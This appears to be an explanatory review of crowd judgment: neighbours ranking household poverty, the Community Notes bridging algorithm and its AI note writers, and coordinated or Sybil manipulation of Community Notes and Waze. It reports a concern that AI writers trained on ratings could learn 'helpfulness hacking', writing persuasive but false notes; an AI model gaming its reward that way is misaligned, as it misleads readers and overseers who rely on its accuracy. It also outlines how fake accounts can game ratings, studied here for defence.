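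Later evidence on outsiders is also fairly reassuring. Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the meetings in Bangladesh systematically passed over ethnic minorities or people with few connections. A 2025 study by Sumarto and others, summarised by Blumenstock and colleagues, found no discrimination against outsiders when Indonesian communities chose recipients. But these results don't rule out favouritism, because leaders can favour their relatives without discriminating against any minority. Aiken and colleagues still warn that residents may try to influence selection committees, and cite 2019 studies of elite capture in Indonesia and rural China.

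The main reason for caution is that the amounts at stake were small. The Indonesian experiment paid $3 and the meetings in Bangladesh allocated $9. A leader who wouldn't risk their reputation for that might risk it for $300, or for a monthly payment that lasts for years.

### Testing whether neighbours add anything to a model

Comparing accuracy can't show whether a model makes the neighbours redundant, because they may make more mistakes overall and still know something missing from the model's data, such as a recent illness. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) propose a direct test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. An analyst pairs cases that have identical model inputs, swaps the human judgments within each pair, and counts the errors again. If the judgments contain no information beyond the model's inputs, swapping them should reduce errors as often as it increases them.

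Suppose an analyst finds 100 pairs of households with identical survey answers. Neighbours have judged each household poor or not poor, and a consumption survey shows who was right:

| Pairs | Judgments and survey results | Effect of swapping the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | The judgments are the same for both households, or the survey results are | None |
| 15 | Neighbours called only the poor household poor | More errors |
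| 5 | Neighbours called only the other household poor | Fewer errors |

Only the last 20 pairs are informative. If the neighbours knew nothing extra, each would be like a coin toss, and the chance of getting 15 or more right would be about 2%. If they got 15 right, the analyst could therefore conclude that they probably do add information. If they got 12 right, the analyst could not conclude this, because the chance of getting 12 or more right by guessing is 25%.

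Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors' decisions to admit or discharge them were correct 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a standard risk score above 2 was correct 66% of the time. Yet among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine inputs to the score, swapping the doctors' decisions made the result worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. The doctors were therefore using information that the score leaves out, perhaps by asking patients whether they take blood thinners.

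The conclusion depends on how the analyst matches households. If neighbours can tell apart two households with identical inputs, they know something that no model trained on those inputs could learn. If the households only have the same score, the neighbours add information to this model, but a better model might extract it from the same data. With 1,578 phone statistics per subscriber, exact matches are practically impossible, so an analyst in Bangladesh would have to match households on the phone model's score. The conclusion also depends on which outcome the analyst measures. If neighbours correctly identify families at risk of future hardship, a test against current consumption may show no added information.

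Nobody has reported this test for the Bangladesh data, but Aiken and colleagues did something similar by adding the community rankings to the models as an extra input. The survey score did not improve. The phone model found 34% of the poorest households instead of 32%, and its AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.64. In Indonesia, by contrast, neighbours' rankings still helped to predict consumption after Alatas and colleagues had controlled for every variable in the survey score. Neighbours there knew something the survey missed, even though their meetings were less accurate overall.

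In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) turn the test into a prediction method that uses human judgment to distinguish cases that look the same to an algorithm. They found that even when the algorithm is better on average, human judgment can improve predictions for particular cases, which an analyst can identify in advance.

### Combining a ranking with a model's scale

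Neighbours can say that one family is poorer than another, but they can't easily estimate either family's consumption in dollars. A model can, but its estimates may rank families in the wrong order. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines people's ranking with the model's scale.

The first stage merges many people's comparisons into one ranking. It assumes that

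P(person u places i above j) = F(γᵤ × (sᵢ − sⱼ))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the true values of the two items, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The reliability γᵤ is higher for people whose comparisons are more consistent. Software estimates the values and each person's reliability together, much as the Dawid–Skene method does for species names.

The second stage changes the model's scores as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes, until they follow this ranking. Suppose a model predicts daily consumption for four households, and the neighbours rank them from A, the poorest, to D:

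| Household | Model's prediction | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | $3 |
| B | $5 | $4.50 |
| C | $4 | $4.50 |
| D | $8 | $8 |

Only B and C were in the wrong order, so the method replaces both predictions with their average. The average prediction across all four households remains $5. If the model had underestimated everyone's consumption by half, the ranking couldn't correct the error.

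Xie and colleagues prove that if the combined ranking is correct and the model's order is not, the calibrated scores are closer to the truth than the model's own. The probability of this improvement approaches 1 as people make more comparisons, if the differences between items are large compared with the noise. The proof assumes that people's errors are independent of one another and of the model's, and that everyone is trying to judge the same quantity. Neighbours who all overlook the same hidden debts, or who rank by vulnerability instead of consumption, would break these assumptions.

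The researchers tested the method on two tasks with known answers, neither of which concerned poverty. In the first, 624 people compared the reading difficulty of 490 documents, and the researchers added noise to the model's training data. The model's mean squared error was 29.0. With one version of the first stage, the error was 8.7 for people's estimates alone and 8.1 for the combination. With another version, people's estimates alone were slightly more accurate than the combination.

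In the second task, 300 people judged the number of dots in 30 images, while counting software received damaged copies of the same images. Calibration reduced the software's mean squared error from 11.75 to about 9.6. The method is meant for situations like this, where people have better information than the software, so the result is weaker evidence about cases where both have the same information.

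A badly wrong ranking makes the method useless. When the researchers reversed more and more of the comparisons in the reading test, accuracy fell gradually until about 500 reversals, then collapsed as the scores became nearly identical. The same would have happened to the four households if the neighbours had ranked them in exactly the opposite order, because the method would have averaged all four predictions to $5.

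The method also relies on people being better at comparing things than at rating them. This was true for the dots, but in the Bangladesh survey the opposite held for poverty. Respondents rated their neighbours on a five-step scale and also ranked them from worst-off to best-off. The ratings had a correlation of 0.23 with consumption, and the rankings only 0.03. One likely reason is that each person ranked households from a single neighbourhood, so the rankings contain no information about which neighbourhoods are poorer. Giving more weight to reliable neighbours might help, but each respondent was asked about only eight households, which is little evidence for estimating anyone's reliability.

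## Volunteer ratings and AI writers in Community Notes

An average of neighbours' ratings counts everyone equally. On a social media platform, such an average would often show only which political camp has more raters, because people's mistakes about contested posts tend to follow their politics. In Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate one another's work. Instead of averaging the ratings, the system shows a correction publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This kind of scoring rule is called a bridging algorithm.

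X began Community Notes as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems. Wack and Warren (2026) count 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings up to October 2026 in *Fact-check?*. Since September 2025, AI programs have also written notes, but only people can rate notes.

### From a request to a displayed note

Users who doubt a post can request a note on it. A contributor, a volunteer enrolled in the programme, may then write one. The contributor marks the post as potentially misleading or not misleading, and usually links to a source. New contributors must rate other people's notes for a while before writing their own. Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as "note not needed". According to X, a note becomes public once enough contributors with different points of view have rated it helpful.

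X displayed 8.9% of the human-written notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and rejected 4.1%, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the American think tank R Street. Most of the others still needed more ratings. Some had too few raters, while a filter had blocked others because their early ratings divided sharply by viewpoint, even if most were positive.

Notes that call a post accurate never appear in public, however well people rate them. Wack and Warren examined the published scoring code and found that both rules for displaying notes exclude these notes.

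### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the algorithm as an equation that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = general average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The general average is how favourably people rate notes overall, and the rater term adjusts for people who are unusually generous or strict. The product at the end, the viewpoint match, is positive when a note appeals to the rater's camp and negative when it appeals to the opposite camp. The note term is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and only this term counts towards whether the note is displayed.

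The software estimates all the terms together from the ratings, so people who tend to like the same notes get similar viewpoints. Although raters don't state their politics, these viewpoints correspond closely to left and right, as Li and Bakker report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and all of them answer honestly instead of voting strategically. To keep the arithmetic simple, set the general average and the rater terms to zero. In the larger camp, 90% find Note A helpful, but only 30% of the smaller camp do. The ratings of Note A then give two equations:

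note term + note's viewpoint = 0.90

note term − note's viewpoint = 0.30

The solution is a note term of 0.60 and a viewpoint of 0.30. Note B has the approval of 70% of each camp, so its viewpoint is zero:

| | Larger camp (80) | Smaller camp (20) | Raw average | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.60 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |

Note A has the higher simple average, but the bridging algorithm scores Note B higher. If the larger camp grew tenfold, Note A's simple average would rise to 89%, but its note term would stay at 0.60.

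The example puts the zero of the viewpoint scale halfway between the camps. If the zero were at the average rater, the same ratings would give Note A a note term of 0.78, equal to its raw average, and the bridging would disappear. The real software has no fixed zero, but it penalises large note terms, which favours explaining ratings by viewpoint where possible.

### Where volunteers steer the AI writers

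Developers can register AI programs that fetch posts from X and propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these programs, the Community Writer, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work for the team at SpaceXAI that runs Community Notes, so they are reporting on their own product. However, the Community Writer uses the same public interface as outside developers, and the team has published its code.

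Volunteers influence the program before it writes anything, because it works only on posts that users have questioned. X sorts these posts into four feeds. In June 2026 the smallest feed received about 430 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The largest received about 24,000, and a post could be included after a single reply asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether it was true. The sorting also depends on how earlier requests by the same people turned out.

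Past ratings then train the models that choose posts and write notes. One model, trained on earlier posts, predicts which new posts will end up with a displayed note. A version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data researches the chosen posts and drafts notes, alongside an ordinary Grok model.

The software also predicts ratings to filter the drafts. One model estimates whether volunteers would find a draft helpful. Another compares it with the program's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures, and rejects drafts that repeat an identifiable mistake. Over 28 days, the largest feed shrank as follows:

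| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Judged promising by the first model | 116,649 |
| With a draft note | 76,787 |
| With a submitted note | 8,981 |
| With a displayed note | 946 |

Volunteers therefore had a chance to rate the program's notes on only 1.3% of these posts. For the rest, software made the decision, partly by predicting what volunteers would think.

Once a note is open for rating, the program checks its ratings every 60 seconds. From the third rating on, it can delete a note that seems unlikely to succeed, based on how raters with different viewpoints have responded.

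Finally, volunteers' verdicts determine how many notes an AI writer may submit. X calculates a hit rate:

hit rate = (displayed notes − rejected notes) / all notes

A writer with 18 displayed and 3 rejected notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 15% and can write 200 notes a day. At 10% it could write only 50, and at 20% it could write the maximum of 500. Deleted notes still count in the total, so a writer can't protect its quota by deleting failures.

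In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the displayed ones, while using 22% of the ratings. It had nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other human and AI writers combined.

Part of this efficiency comes from deleting notes early, so a note can't recover if later raters would have disagreed with the first three. The model that picks promising posts also wrongly discards some where a note could succeed. The largest feed contained 73% of the posts on which a human note succeeded, but only 56% remained after the model filtered it, a loss of about a quarter.

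The quota also discourages notes, even accurate ones, on subjects where agreement is rare. In R Street's data, X displayed 13.2% of AI notes about war and conflict, compared with 18.0% of AI notes overall.

### The shortage of raters

AI writers can produce notes easily, but volunteers still have to spend time rating each one. Miller and colleagues find that a note generally needs about 10 ratings before X displays it and about 5 before X rejects it. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a decision had fewer than 10 ratings.

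R Street divided all the ratings that each group of notes received by the number of notes displayed, which gave 304 ratings per displayed AI note and 908 per displayed human note. It also identified 7,040 AI notes that received too few ratings to reach a verdict, and projected that X would display 88% of them if volunteers rated them all. That projection is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that neglected notes are as good as those that reached a verdict. Volunteers choose what to rate, and some notes may lack ratings because people looked at them and thought they were unnecessary.

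To relieve the shortage, R Street suggests adding AI raters, whose ratings would count for less than a person's. Li and colleagues argue that only people should decide which notes to display, because public trust in the system depends on who evaluates the notes. Another objection is statistical: an AI rater trained on past ratings would predict human opinion rather than add an independent opinion, and the Community Writer already filters its drafts with such predictions.

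Li and colleagues also warned that people might stop contributing if AI writers dominated the system. R Street's figures don't show this happening in the first months. AI writers wrote 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, while people kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 a month.

By June 2026, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human note. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. But some of these posts may never have attracted a human writer, and the figure alone is consistent with either explanation. Another 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI note, so people still covered many posts that the AI writers missed.

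### Notes that people and Grok revise together

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words, and Grok may then write a new version. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all the collaborative notes up to 5 May, which came to 19,146 notes, counting each version separately, on 10,600 posts.

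About 40% of the suggestions disputed a factual claim, and 21% concerned whether the post needed a note at all. Grok was most likely to adopt criticism of sources (38% of such suggestions) and advice on wording (31%). It adopted only 4% of the suggestions that objected to the use of AI and 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion.

The suggestions Grok adopted most often did not always help the most. De and colleagues compared the note terms before and after 285 revisions. The terms rose by about 0.08 to 0.09 more when a revision included a challenge to a claim, a comment on whether the note was needed, or an edit to the wording. Criticism of sources and requests for more context had no clear effect. Improvements were larger after suggestions from people who had rated many notes and smaller after suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints.

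On average, the final version of a note scored higher than the first draft, but some of the gain could be a statistical artefact. The software replaces a draft more readily after bad ratings, and some drafts get bad ratings by chance. Their replacements would tend to score higher even if the text were no better. The raters also changed between versions, and only 41% of those who rated the first version rated the second.

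X displayed 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 9.0% of notes written by people alone and 14.1% of those written by AI alone. Posts had fewer than two versions on average, so the collaborative rate would still be the lowest if posts were counted instead of versions.

A lack of raters explains much of it. Collaborative notes had a median of 5 raters, even when De and colleagues counted everyone who had rated any version. AI notes had 12 and human notes 23. Each new version also starts without the previous version's ratings, so revising a note loses ratings that it needs to be displayed. De and colleagues suggest carrying the old ratings forward. For example, if people who rated both versions scored the new one 0.1 higher on average, the software could add 0.1 to the ratings from people who rated only the old one.

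The posts that received collaborative notes may also be harder to write about. More than three quarters of them had no other note, but De and colleagues did not measure how difficult the posts were.

### How timing distorts comparisons

Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used one model to search the web and X for evidence, and another to decide whether a post needed a note and write the note. The AI writer published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts.

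X displayed 18.0% of human notes and 13.1% of AI notes, but people could write immediately, while AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes.

A note with fewer ratings gets a lower score because of the penalty on large note terms. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the estimate is

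estimated note term = n / (n + λ) × average unexplained approval

Here n is the number of ratings and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 10 and two equally good notes each have an average unexplained approval of 0.40. The note with 22 ratings scores 0.28, and the note with 51 scores 0.33. If the threshold for display lies between these scores, the public sees only the note with more ratings.

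Li and Bakker dealt with this problem in several ways:

| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Displayed, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Average score, using only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Rated helpful by left-leaning raters | 80% | 68% |
| Rated helpful by neutral raters | 90% | 77% |
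| Rated helpful by right-leaning raters | 73% | 67% |

The difference in display rates nearly disappeared among notes written at about the same time, though this comparison covered only 405 notes. All three groups also rated AI notes somewhat higher. The advantage was small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The person rated both equally in 71% of these cases and rated the AI note higher in 54% of the rest.

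R Street found a large difference in the opposite direction, with X displaying 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. But it compared notes on different posts. AI writers choose from posts that other users have already questioned, while people can write about any post, including those that few others will see. In addition, 17.6% of the human notes called a post accurate, so X could never display them. Without these, the human rate would be about 10.8%.

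Notes that call a post accurate also distort R Street's preferred measure of quality, which is the share of notes X displayed out of those that received a verdict. These notes can count as failures in this measure but never as successes. The share was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes.

R Street also reports that raters take a median of about six hours to reach a verdict on a submitted note, whether an AI or a human wrote it. This excludes the time between the post and the note's submission. If an AI writer submits its note five hours after the post and raters take another six, the public sees the correction eleven hours after the post.

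Timing may now favour the AI writers. In June 2026, when the Community Writer and someone else both wrote notes on a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. Comparisons from that month could therefore make its notes look better than they are, just as the earlier timing disadvantage hid the quality of Li and Bakker's notes.

Both studies found that AI notes correct posts that need no correction more often than human notes do. On posts with both kinds of note, critical raters ticked "note not needed" for 37% of AI notes and 26% of human notes, on average. R Street describes an AI note that correctly explained where a meme character came from, although the post was a joke. Raters were also more likely to praise AI notes for their sources, so the programs seem better at research than at recognising a post's purpose.

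### Training a model on the community's ratings

Li and colleagues proposed using the bridging algorithm to train AI writers directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback often relies on a small group of people, whereas reinforcement learning from community feedback uses ratings from the whole community:

1. The AI writer drafts a note.
2. A reward model, trained on past ratings, predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate the note.
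3. The software calculates a note term from these predicted ratings.
4. Training makes drafts with a high note term more likely.

In the earlier example, Note A would earn a reward of 0.60 and Note B 0.70, so the model would learn to write more notes like B. If the reward were based on average approval, the model would learn to write more notes like A instead.

The Community Writer's version of Grok gets extra training for the same purpose. Miller and colleagues say the training draws on what people previously found helpful, but they don't specify the reward, so it may not follow this proposal exactly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a method that rewards a model according to which research papers attract more citations. That method also learns from a community's behaviour, but a paper can collect many citations without agreement between opposing camps.

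Li and colleagues expect that a model trained only to maximise the note term would settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. A more serious risk, which they call "helpfulness hacking", is that the model learns to write persuasive but false notes.

### Whether agreement means accuracy

People can rate a false note "helpful". If Note B contains a mistake that neither camp notices, while Note A is accurate but unwelcome to the smaller camp, the algorithm would still score Note B higher. It can filter out errors only when the camps disagree about them. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which presents a dataset of notes, similarly warns that a community may favour popularity over truth.

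Researchers led from the University of California at San Diego checked the accuracy of 205 randomly chosen Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines. They found 97% entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and one note (0.5%) inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

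This is strong evidence that agreement and accuracy can go together, at least on a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. It may not hold for breaking news or a disputed event in a war. The notes were from the year after December 2022, before any AI writers had joined.

A review, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), finds substantial agreement between contributors and professional fact-checkers. Some of this agreement is expected, because contributors use the professionals' work. One note in twenty explicitly cites a fact-checking source, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) describes notes as often reliant on professional fact-checkers. If platforms stop funding professional fact-checking because they have community notes, the notes could become less accurate.

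The accuracy of displayed notes also says nothing about the misleading posts that have none. Wack and Warren studied this with 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok to verify. Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true and the rest false. They then looked at which posts had received notes:

| | Posts judged false | Posts judged true | Ratio |
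|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody wrote a note calling the post misleading | 25.4% | 10.0% | 2.5 |
| X displayed such a note, if there was one | 27.5% | 15.5% | 1.8 |
| X displayed a note, all posts | 7.0% | 1.6% | 4.4 |

The final ratio is the likelihood ratio of a displayed note. By Bayes' rule, a displayed note raises the chance that one of these posts is false from 49% to about 80%. If no note is displayed, the chance falls only to 47%. The ratings help separate false posts from true ones, but the writers' choice of posts contributes more.

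Some of the notes on true posts were justified. More than a third of the displayed ones addressed a post's framing, context or details without disputing its main claim.

This test's main weakness is that Grok supplied the ground truth. A second AI system, Perplexity, agreed with 84% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Random errors by Grok would make the notes look worse at separating true from false than they are. But raters could read Grok's public answers, and some AI writers use Grok for their research. If the notes repeated Grok's mistakes as a result, the test would overstate their accuracy.

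Users were about as likely to question a true post as a false one, but the system can publicly correct only the false ones. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in this sample, and 61% of the ratings on these notes were "helpful", compared with 50% for notes that called a post misleading. X displayed none of the confirming notes. According to its documentation, X plans to make such notes eligible for "helpful" status.

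Professional fact-checkers want experts to review the harder claims. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, interviewed 29 of them. Many saw Community Notes as useful for simple claims but too slow and lacking the expertise for contentious ones. Fact-checkers have a stake in the question, since Meta has replaced its fact-checking partners in the United States with community notes. Still, expert review would add a check on accuracy that doesn't depend on raters' approval.

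Li and colleagues would instead give raters more help, such as having one AI model criticise a note and another defend it before people vote. Either approach matters more as AI writers improve, because they are trained to write notes that win approval, and a model that is good at research can also assemble convincing evidence for a false claim. Experts could look for such misleading notes by checking a random sample of displayed AI notes, as the researchers in San Diego did for notes about vaccines.

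## Coordinated manipulation of Community Notes and Waze

The bridging algorithm treats every account as a separate person with an honest opinion. If ten accounts rate a note under a politician's post "not helpful" within an hour, they may belong to ten supporters who each disliked the note, ten supporters whom somebody asked to vote it down, or one person who controls all ten accounts. Computer scientists call the last case a Sybil attack.

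Honest bias, fake accounts and organised supporters can produce ratings that look the same, but they need different remedies. Ratings from the other camp can balance honest bias. Identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, but organised supporters pass them because they are real people.

### Honest raters who can't agree

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated X's raters because nobody knows the real ones' true motives. The study created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known qualities and viewpoints, generated about 1.8 million ratings and ran X's published algorithm on them. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in most conditions, and 30% to 40% in the mildest. That share rose above 80% when raters differed widely in generosity. When the notes strongly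 favoured one side, almost 80% of the published notes were unhelpful.

Sparse ratings probably explain much of the loss. In a smaller test, where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. Many of the mistakes were minor. In the mildest condition, the published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication.

The simulated ratings match X's data in the mix of verdicts and in how many ratings each note receives, but the researchers had to assume how biased people are. Their percentages therefore show how sensitive the algorithm is to bias, but don't measure how many helpful notes X hides.

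Agreement can also break down after a note appears. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about politics or health and from posts by prominent users.

Displaying a note attracts raters. The number of ratings jumped by 39% when a note appeared, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable, even for those notes. But approval rose among people who usually agree with the note's author and fell among people who usually disagree. A note could therefore disappear while favourable ratings still outnumbered unfavourable ones.

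When the researchers reran the algorithm without the opponents' later ratings, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised or strategic rating than because of poor quality. The test only partly supports this conclusion, because removing the ratings of a note's most likely critics raises its score whether or not those critics are right. That opponents also turned against notes citing high-quality sources is stronger evidence. Some notes may also reach the threshold through chance in the early ratings and then fall below it without any backlash. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias from coordination.

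Raters can fail to agree even on a matter of public record. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across both updates, more than either of his main rivals.

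In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page, but X displayed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but no consensus. The Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had checked the records and called the claim false.

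DiResta attributes the deadlock to partisan distrust. That is plausible, though the counts don't reveal who rated the notes or whether anyone organised them.

### Groups that vote together

Truong and colleagues also added raters who deliberately voted against helpful notes. When about 12% of all raters did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. Groups that targeted only one side's notes needed between 5% and 19% of the raters to hide 90% of them, depending on how polarised the other raters were and which notes they chose to rate. When the other raters had no such bias, these groups hardly affected notes from the side they did not target.

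The Community Notes algorithm filters out manipulators by dropping raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the final verdicts. This works only while there are too few manipulators to change the verdicts, because once they can, their ratings match and the filter keeps them.

X's data contain about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 people. Hiding a single note may take far fewer. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts as not helpful. X had begun to display the note about three hours after its author proposed it, and stopped displaying it roughly a day later. Journalists found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another. The timing suggests that the request may have worked, but nobody has shown how many subscribers responded.

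A British case provides better evidence of coordination. The news site Indicator identified five accounts that tried to protect 84 posts by the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts during the 2024 election. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on these posts. They also regularly wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two were active almost exclusively during the election. Five strangers with similar opinions would be unlikely to behave this way. Indicator doesn't know who ran the accounts, and one person could have controlled all five.

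Indicator also found that an unusually high share of the notes on these posts lost their "helpful" status. This doesn't establish that the five accounts caused the losses. If X had displayed 40 of the notes, about 12 would have disappeared at the ordinary rate. More would probably disappear from a prime minister's posts during an election, because such posts attract many honest opponents. Some of the network's objections were correct, so other raters may have reached the same view independently.

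X publishes its code and ratings, so a researcher could rerun the algorithm without these five accounts and count how many notes would have kept their status. That would measure the direct effect of their votes but miss any raters their "no note needed" arguments persuaded.

### How few ratings can create a false consensus

A group can also promote a note instead of hiding it. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) examined this using X's historical data and ran every test offline. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X.

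The Community Notes algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so coordinated accounts can build rating histories that make them look like political opponents. If they then all support the same note, the algorithm counts this as agreement between opposing sides. One person controlling all the accounts can get the same result as a group.

The researchers calculated how many extra ratings would lift a note's score to 0.40, the usual threshold for display. This table gives the share of notes for which fewer than ten were enough:

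| Notes with a score below | Viewpoints that fake raters reached in a simulation | Full range of viewpoints among real raters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the level for rejection) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main figure, 10.7%, assumes that the accounts can appear as extreme as any real rater, and 7.0% is closer to what the researchers achieved. "Lower quality" means only that the algorithm gave a note a below-average score. Such notes can include accurate ones that one camp rejects, like those on the Los Angeles rumour, so 10.7% is not the share of false notes that a group could promote.

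The calculation also ignores other users' reactions. A displayed note attracts new raters, who may push it back below the threshold. It leaves out X's other safeguards, which would stop some attempts. However, the researchers searched for the best ratings one at a time, so a better search might need fewer. They estimate that manipulating one note costs about $30, nearly all of it for keeping ten accounts with verified phone numbers.

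Their analysis also found that an honest "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. The algorithm in effect fits a straight line to a note's ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis, and the note term depends on the line's height at the centre. Suppose all of a note's raters are moderately left-wing and like it. If someone further left then rejects it, the line tilts upwards to the right, and its height at the centre can rise, which improves the note's score.

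X already had several defences. It looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes the same way, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. However, accounts built to look like opponents meet the last requirement automatically.

X has since added a filter based on sampling. Contributors can rate any note they find, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes. The filter calculates a second score from the requested ratings and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. A coordinated group can't choose whom X asks. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to expect ten in the sample, which would raise the cost from about $30 to $3,000.

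This is a sensible defence because it makes manipulation harder without preventing anyone from rating, but it depends on enough of the sampled people answering. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the filter can only withhold notes, so it cannot help an accurate note that a group has voted down. Both the British network and the Telegram channels aimed to vote down accurate notes.

### Simulated cars on Waze

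Fake identities are a more direct threat to Waze, Google's navigation app. Waze estimates traffic speeds from the locations of its users' phones, and shows accidents, hazards and police that drivers report. Its servers receive only app data, which software can send without a phone or a car.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, used simulated cars to manipulate Waze on remote roads in the middle of the night. A single slow simulated car made Waze show congestion when no other users were on the road. In the largest test, 1,000 simulated cars kept a false traffic jam on Waze's map of a Texas highway for most of an hour. The researchers checked that there were no other Waze users for miles and stopped two tests when some appeared. False accident reports also spread to Google Maps, but false congestion did not. *Exploiting Social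 Navigation*, presented at a security conference in 2015, describes a similar attack.

On a busy road, fake cars have to outnumber real ones. The researchers inferred that Waze gave extra weight to the speed of the majority. With three cars at 10 mph and two at 30 mph, the simple average is 18 mph, but their formula for Waze gives about 13. This rule limits the effect of a few parked drivers but gives more influence to anyone who can produce a majority.

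False reports matter because drivers act on them. Waze reroutes people around a jam if another road seems faster. Researchers at an Australian university found that the share of drivers speeding fell from 62% to 12% after a police alert appeared on Waze, according to Digital Trends' *Google's Waze app is being misused by speeding drivers*. Those alerts were about real police, and some drivers may have seen the officers, so a false alert might have a smaller effect.

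### Linking phones that have met

Simulated cars never physically meet real ones, and Wang and colleagues proposed a defence based on this. When two users seem close together, Waze would send one phone a random code to broadcast over Wi-Fi. The other phone would prove it was nearby by sending the code back to Waze. In road tests at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres.

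Each success creates a link between two phones. Over time the links form a network that connects most real users to each other and to a few trusted places, such as cafés with public Wi-Fi. Simulated phones can link only to one another and to real phones that the attacker carries around. A detection algorithm takes short random walks along the links from the trusted places. The walks rarely reach the simulated phones, so the algorithm gives them low trust scores.

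The researchers tested the method on a simulated network of 10,000 honest users and 1,000 fake ones. When the attacker had one real phone, the AUC was above 0.98, meaning a fake user almost always ranked below an honest one. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones that met other drivers to reduce detection to guesswork. These results depend on how often real drivers meet. The researchers took that rate from general models of human encounters because they had no suitable data from Waze.

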